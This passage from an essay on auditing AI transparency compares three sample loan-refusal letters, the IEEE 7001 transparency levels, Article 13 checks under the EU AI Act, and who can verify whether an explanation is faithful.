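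One reason to let an assessor trade one quality for another is that the qualities can conflict. If the assessor sets high minimums for both "comprehensive" and "understandable", a single document about a complicated model may be unable to meet both. A pass-or-fail rule also treats a nearly adequate letter like a useless one, and gives a bank no reason to improve a letter that has passed. Sometimes a trade is plainly right. Winfield and colleagues mention incidents in which everyone nearby needs an immediate warning, and an alarm then serves people better than a full account of the fault.

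A sensible compromise is to set a minimum for each quality according to the disclosure's purpose, and to allow trade-offs between them only above those minimums. A reader can usually tell when a letter is confusing or a file won't open, and she can complain, but she can't tell that a clear letter is false or that it leaves out something she has never heard of. The assessor should therefore be strictest about faithfulness and about omissions that would change what the reader does.

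### Three letters to the applicant

The applicant has a low income, high debt and a missed payment. She scored 560, and the minimum is 620. Suppose the bank considers three letters, each of which begins by telling her that it has refused the loan:

- The table letter prints the full scoring table, with all eight kinds of applicant, their scores and the decisions, and adds no comment.
- The one-reason letter says only, "The main reason was a missed payment."
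- The what-if letter reads, "Your high debt and your missed payment cost you 50 points each. Lower debt alone would have brought approval. Clearing the missed payment alone would not."

The bank would post any of them on the day of the decision and offer a version that works with a screen reader.

| Qualifier | Table letter | One-reason letter | What-if letter | Evidence the mark needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
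| Meaningful | partial | partial | pass | her likely questions, and what each answer lets her do |
| Faithful | pass | fail | partial | runs of the model with her details changed |
| Comprehensive | partial | fail | fail | the features the model used, and what she needs to contest the refusal |
| Accessible | pass | pass | pass | the posting date, and a trial with a screen reader |
| Understandable | probably fail | pass | probably pass | a comprehension test on people like her |

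The table letter is the most faithful because the table is the model. But the applicant has to work out which row is hers, and the letter doesn't tell her what counts as "high debt" or how to ask for a review. Eight rows are simpler than the complex formula that the Court of Justice ruled out, so a patient applicant might work it out, but she could not do so with the bank's real model. The table would be more useful to a debt adviser, who could check any other letter from the bank against it.

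The one-reason letter is the easiest to read. It gets a partial mark for "meaningful" because the applicant can dispute the missed payment if it is a clerk's mistake. The bank could defend the phrase "main reason" because a missed payment carries the largest single penalty, but most readers would take it to mean that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. Running the model without it shows that she would still have scored only 610, too low for approval. In a comprehension test that asked what change would have got her the loan, many people would probably choose the wrong one. If they can repeat what the letter said, the assessor should count their wrong answers against faithfulness, because they understood the letter and it misled them.

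Both what-if statements in the remaining letter are true, and the Court suggested that information of this kind could be enough. The weak part is "50 points each". Those figures are Shapley values, which split the extra penalty for having both low income and high debt equally between the two. An applicant who adds 50 to 560 gets 610 for either change, and will wonder why only one of them brings approval. To assess the figures, an assessor would need to know which method produced them and whom the bank compared the applicant with, and the letter gives neither.

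The what-if letter also omits her low income, which lowered her score by 40 points, calculated by the same method. This omission is serious because the Court requires that a person be able to understand which of her data the company used. All three letters therefore fail under a rule of minimums, although the what-if letter is clearly the best one to revise. The bank could delete the points, name all three facts that counted against her, state how low her debt would have to be, and explain how to request a review. Deleting the points makes the letter shorter, more faithful and easier to follow, so the qualities do not conflict here.

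### The levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021 has a separate transparency scale for each of five stakeholder groups, rather than a single overall mark. The groups are users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the published levels as ranging from minimally acceptable to stringent. Winfield and colleagues give abbreviated versions of two scales from the 2021 draft, as they apply to robots.

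| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | a device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | an interactive visualisation or simulation | a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | a function that answers "why did you just do that?" | a log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
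| 4 | a function that answers "what would you do if … ?" | a log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | not defined | tools for visualising the log |

Unlike the investigators' levels, the users' levels do not build on one another, so a designer can provide the simulation without the manual. A system meets each level if the required feature is demonstrably present. For level 4, an assessor of the loan system might look for a working tool that lets users change an applicant's debts and see the new decision.

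A present-or-absent test is quick, and two assessors should usually agree on the result. But it doesn't show whether the tool's answers match the model. A tool that gave false answers would not comply, because the standard's definition of transparency requires information to be honest, but the assessor would need a separate test to detect this. The levels for users also describe what a system offers, not whether people understand it.

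An assessment produces a profile of the levels a system reaches for each group. Winfield and colleagues assess a fictional robot teddy bear as an example. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, because it comes with a manual and an online visual guide, and level 1 for the public, because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes. It reaches level 2 for each of the other groups. The groups' needs are independent, so a good data log for investigators can't make up for a missing manual. But a system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for only one group. Winfield and colleagues call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want assessors to report the whole profile.

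The standard covers loan recommendation systems, but it isn't obvious which of its groups the applicant belongs to. The loan officer is the user. If the applicant counts as a member of the public, the lowest level only requires the system to identify itself as autonomous, and the next levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. An assessor could reasonably apply the users' scale to the applicant instead.

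Designers can also use the standard to write a specification before they build a system. In a second example, a maker of cleaning robots for hospitals records which levels it will meet and why it doesn't need the higher ones. A bank could do the same when it buys a credit model, so that a later assessor could examine its reasons. Winfield, who chaired the working group, presented the standard at an AI Standards Hub webinar a month before the London workshop, but the workshop's definition contains no levels.

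### Document review and technical tests for Article 13

Buscemi and colleagues propose eight checks for transparency under Article 13 of the AI Act. Six are controls, in which an assessor reviews documents, notices or procedures to confirm that model cards and dataset descriptions exist, users know they are dealing with AI, the provider discloses limitations and known risks, and the text explains technical terms in plain language. The other two are tests of the system. One checks that it explains individual outputs by a recognised method, and the other checks for visual tools that highlight the relevant parts of an input. Such tools suit images better than credit scores.

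Combining the two is a good idea because documents can describe a feature that does not work. But neither test compares an explanation with the model's behaviour. A credit system that used SHAP to produce the one-reason letter could pass both, because SHAP is a recognised method and the sentence is easy to read. The plain-language check also relies on an assessor's reading of the text and doesn't test whether applicants understand it.

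Buscemi and colleagues describe their list as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, so an assessor can add reruns of the model and a comprehension test. Two checks under other headings are also useful, namely whether the system supports assistive technologies (under fairness) and whether people can contest its outcomes (under accountability). The researchers are applying their scheme to a system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by Scania. Engineers read that system's explanations, so the researchers will learn little from this case about how the checks work for laypeople.

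A small company might prefer one of the free online tools meant to check compliance with the Act. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of them, including one from the European Commission. They ran six invented cases through the eight tools that use questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports. Many reports gave a plausible risk category without establishing whether the company was a provider or a deployer, and their advice often restated the law instead of naming a next step. Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are useful only for early orientation and may create a false sense of compliance. This matters because people use the tools, the most popular of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

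### Who assesses, and what outsiders can check

Companies that provide credit-scoring software assess their own compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of the high-risk systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III follow a procedure called internal control, which does not involve a notified body (an independent organisation that a state has authorised to certify products). Only the biometric systems in point 1 may need a notified body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other points, and must consider how well internal control has worked. The Commission's online text does not yet include the July 2026 amendments, so a provider should check the current version.

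Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps by which a provider assesses its own system. The provider verifies its quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and verifies its design and development process. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

Those requirements include Article 13, which covers the manual for the bank, but not Article 86, which covers the explanation to the applicant. So the Act requires no one to assess the refusal letter before the bank sends it. An authority, usually the national financial supervisor in a bank's case, may examine it later, perhaps after a complaint. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the EU's AI Office exclusive supervision of many systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model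 inside them, but not of systems that financial institutions provide under the financial supervisor's authority. If the bank bought a letter-reading tool from the developer of the underlying language model, the AI Office would probably supervise the developer while the national authority supervised the bank.

Much of the checking will therefore fall to outsiders without access to the model, who can judge some qualifiers far better than others.

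| Qualifier | What an outsider can check without the model |
| --- | --- |
| Accessible | almost everything, by trying to find, open and read the disclosure |
| Understandable | almost everything, by testing it on readers |
| Meaningful | whether it answers the questions that readers have |
| Comprehensive | whether items on a checklist are missing, but not whether the bank has hidden something nobody thought to list |
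| Faithful | only whether it contradicts itself, other disclosures or known outcomes |

Contradictions like the one between CK's refusal and the good credit Dun & Bradstreet reported to her can still reveal a good deal. A consumer group could collect letters from many refused applicants and look for people with the same details who were given different reasons. Or it could follow applicants who made the change their letter recommended and applied again. A second refusal would justify questioning the bank, but it would not prove that the letter was false, because the bank might have changed its model or minimum score.

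The court in Vienna worried that if people could not verify an explanation, a company could give them a false one. It asked the Court of Justice whether an explanation must contain enough information for the person to check it. The Court of Justice did not include such a requirement in its answer, but pointed out that people have a separate right to see their data and check that they are correct, and that CK could demand the credit profile that led to the refusal. With those, she could find an error in her records, but not a false explanation of how the model used correct ones. Judging whether a disclosure is faithful therefore requires an authority or auditor who can run the model.

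### Informed but powerless

Suppose the bank's letter has all five qualities. The applicant understands exactly why the bank refused her and thinks the penalty for one late bill is unfair. She can do nothing about it, because the bank will not reconsider and other lenders use the same model.

Ananny and Crawford argue that such cases reveal a flaw in the ideal of transparency itself. Disclosure is supposed to expose bad practice so that somebody corrects it, but this fails when the organisation can withstand the exposure. They point to data brokers, who have withstood repeated calls for openness. If nothing changes after a disclosure, people may become more cynical. Transparency also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information themselves. Ananny and Crawford want people to examine the institutions and technology as a whole instead of only the model, and to ask who holds power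 and, in some cases, whether anyone should build the system at all.

One can reply that the letter adequately informed the applicant and that the remedies failed. She lacks a review by someone with authority to change the decision, or a regulator willing to act on her complaint, and a better letter would not provide either. If the definition of transparency also required that people have power, an assessor would have to call the bank's letter opaque even though it is true and complete, and nobody could tell from that verdict whether the letter or the law needed to change.

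The reply is right about where the fault lies, but the assessor still has a problem. Information is meaningful partly because the reader can act on it, so a bank that abolishes its reviews makes the same letter less meaningful. An organisation can also offer disclosure as a substitute for a remedy. Kemper and Kolkman (2018), in *Transparent to whom*, argue that algorithms can't be held accountable without a critical audience, and a single refused applicant is rarely enough of one. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* takes up Ananny and Crawford's suggestion that the limits of transparency can be "openings", and proposes describing systems in ways that are useful to diverse publics.

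An assessor can act on the objection by recording, beside the five marks, who can review the decision, whether that person can reverse it, how long the applicant has to request a review, and how often reviews succeed. If the bank upheld all of the last 500 refusals it reviewed, a reader of the assessment should know that, however good the letter is.
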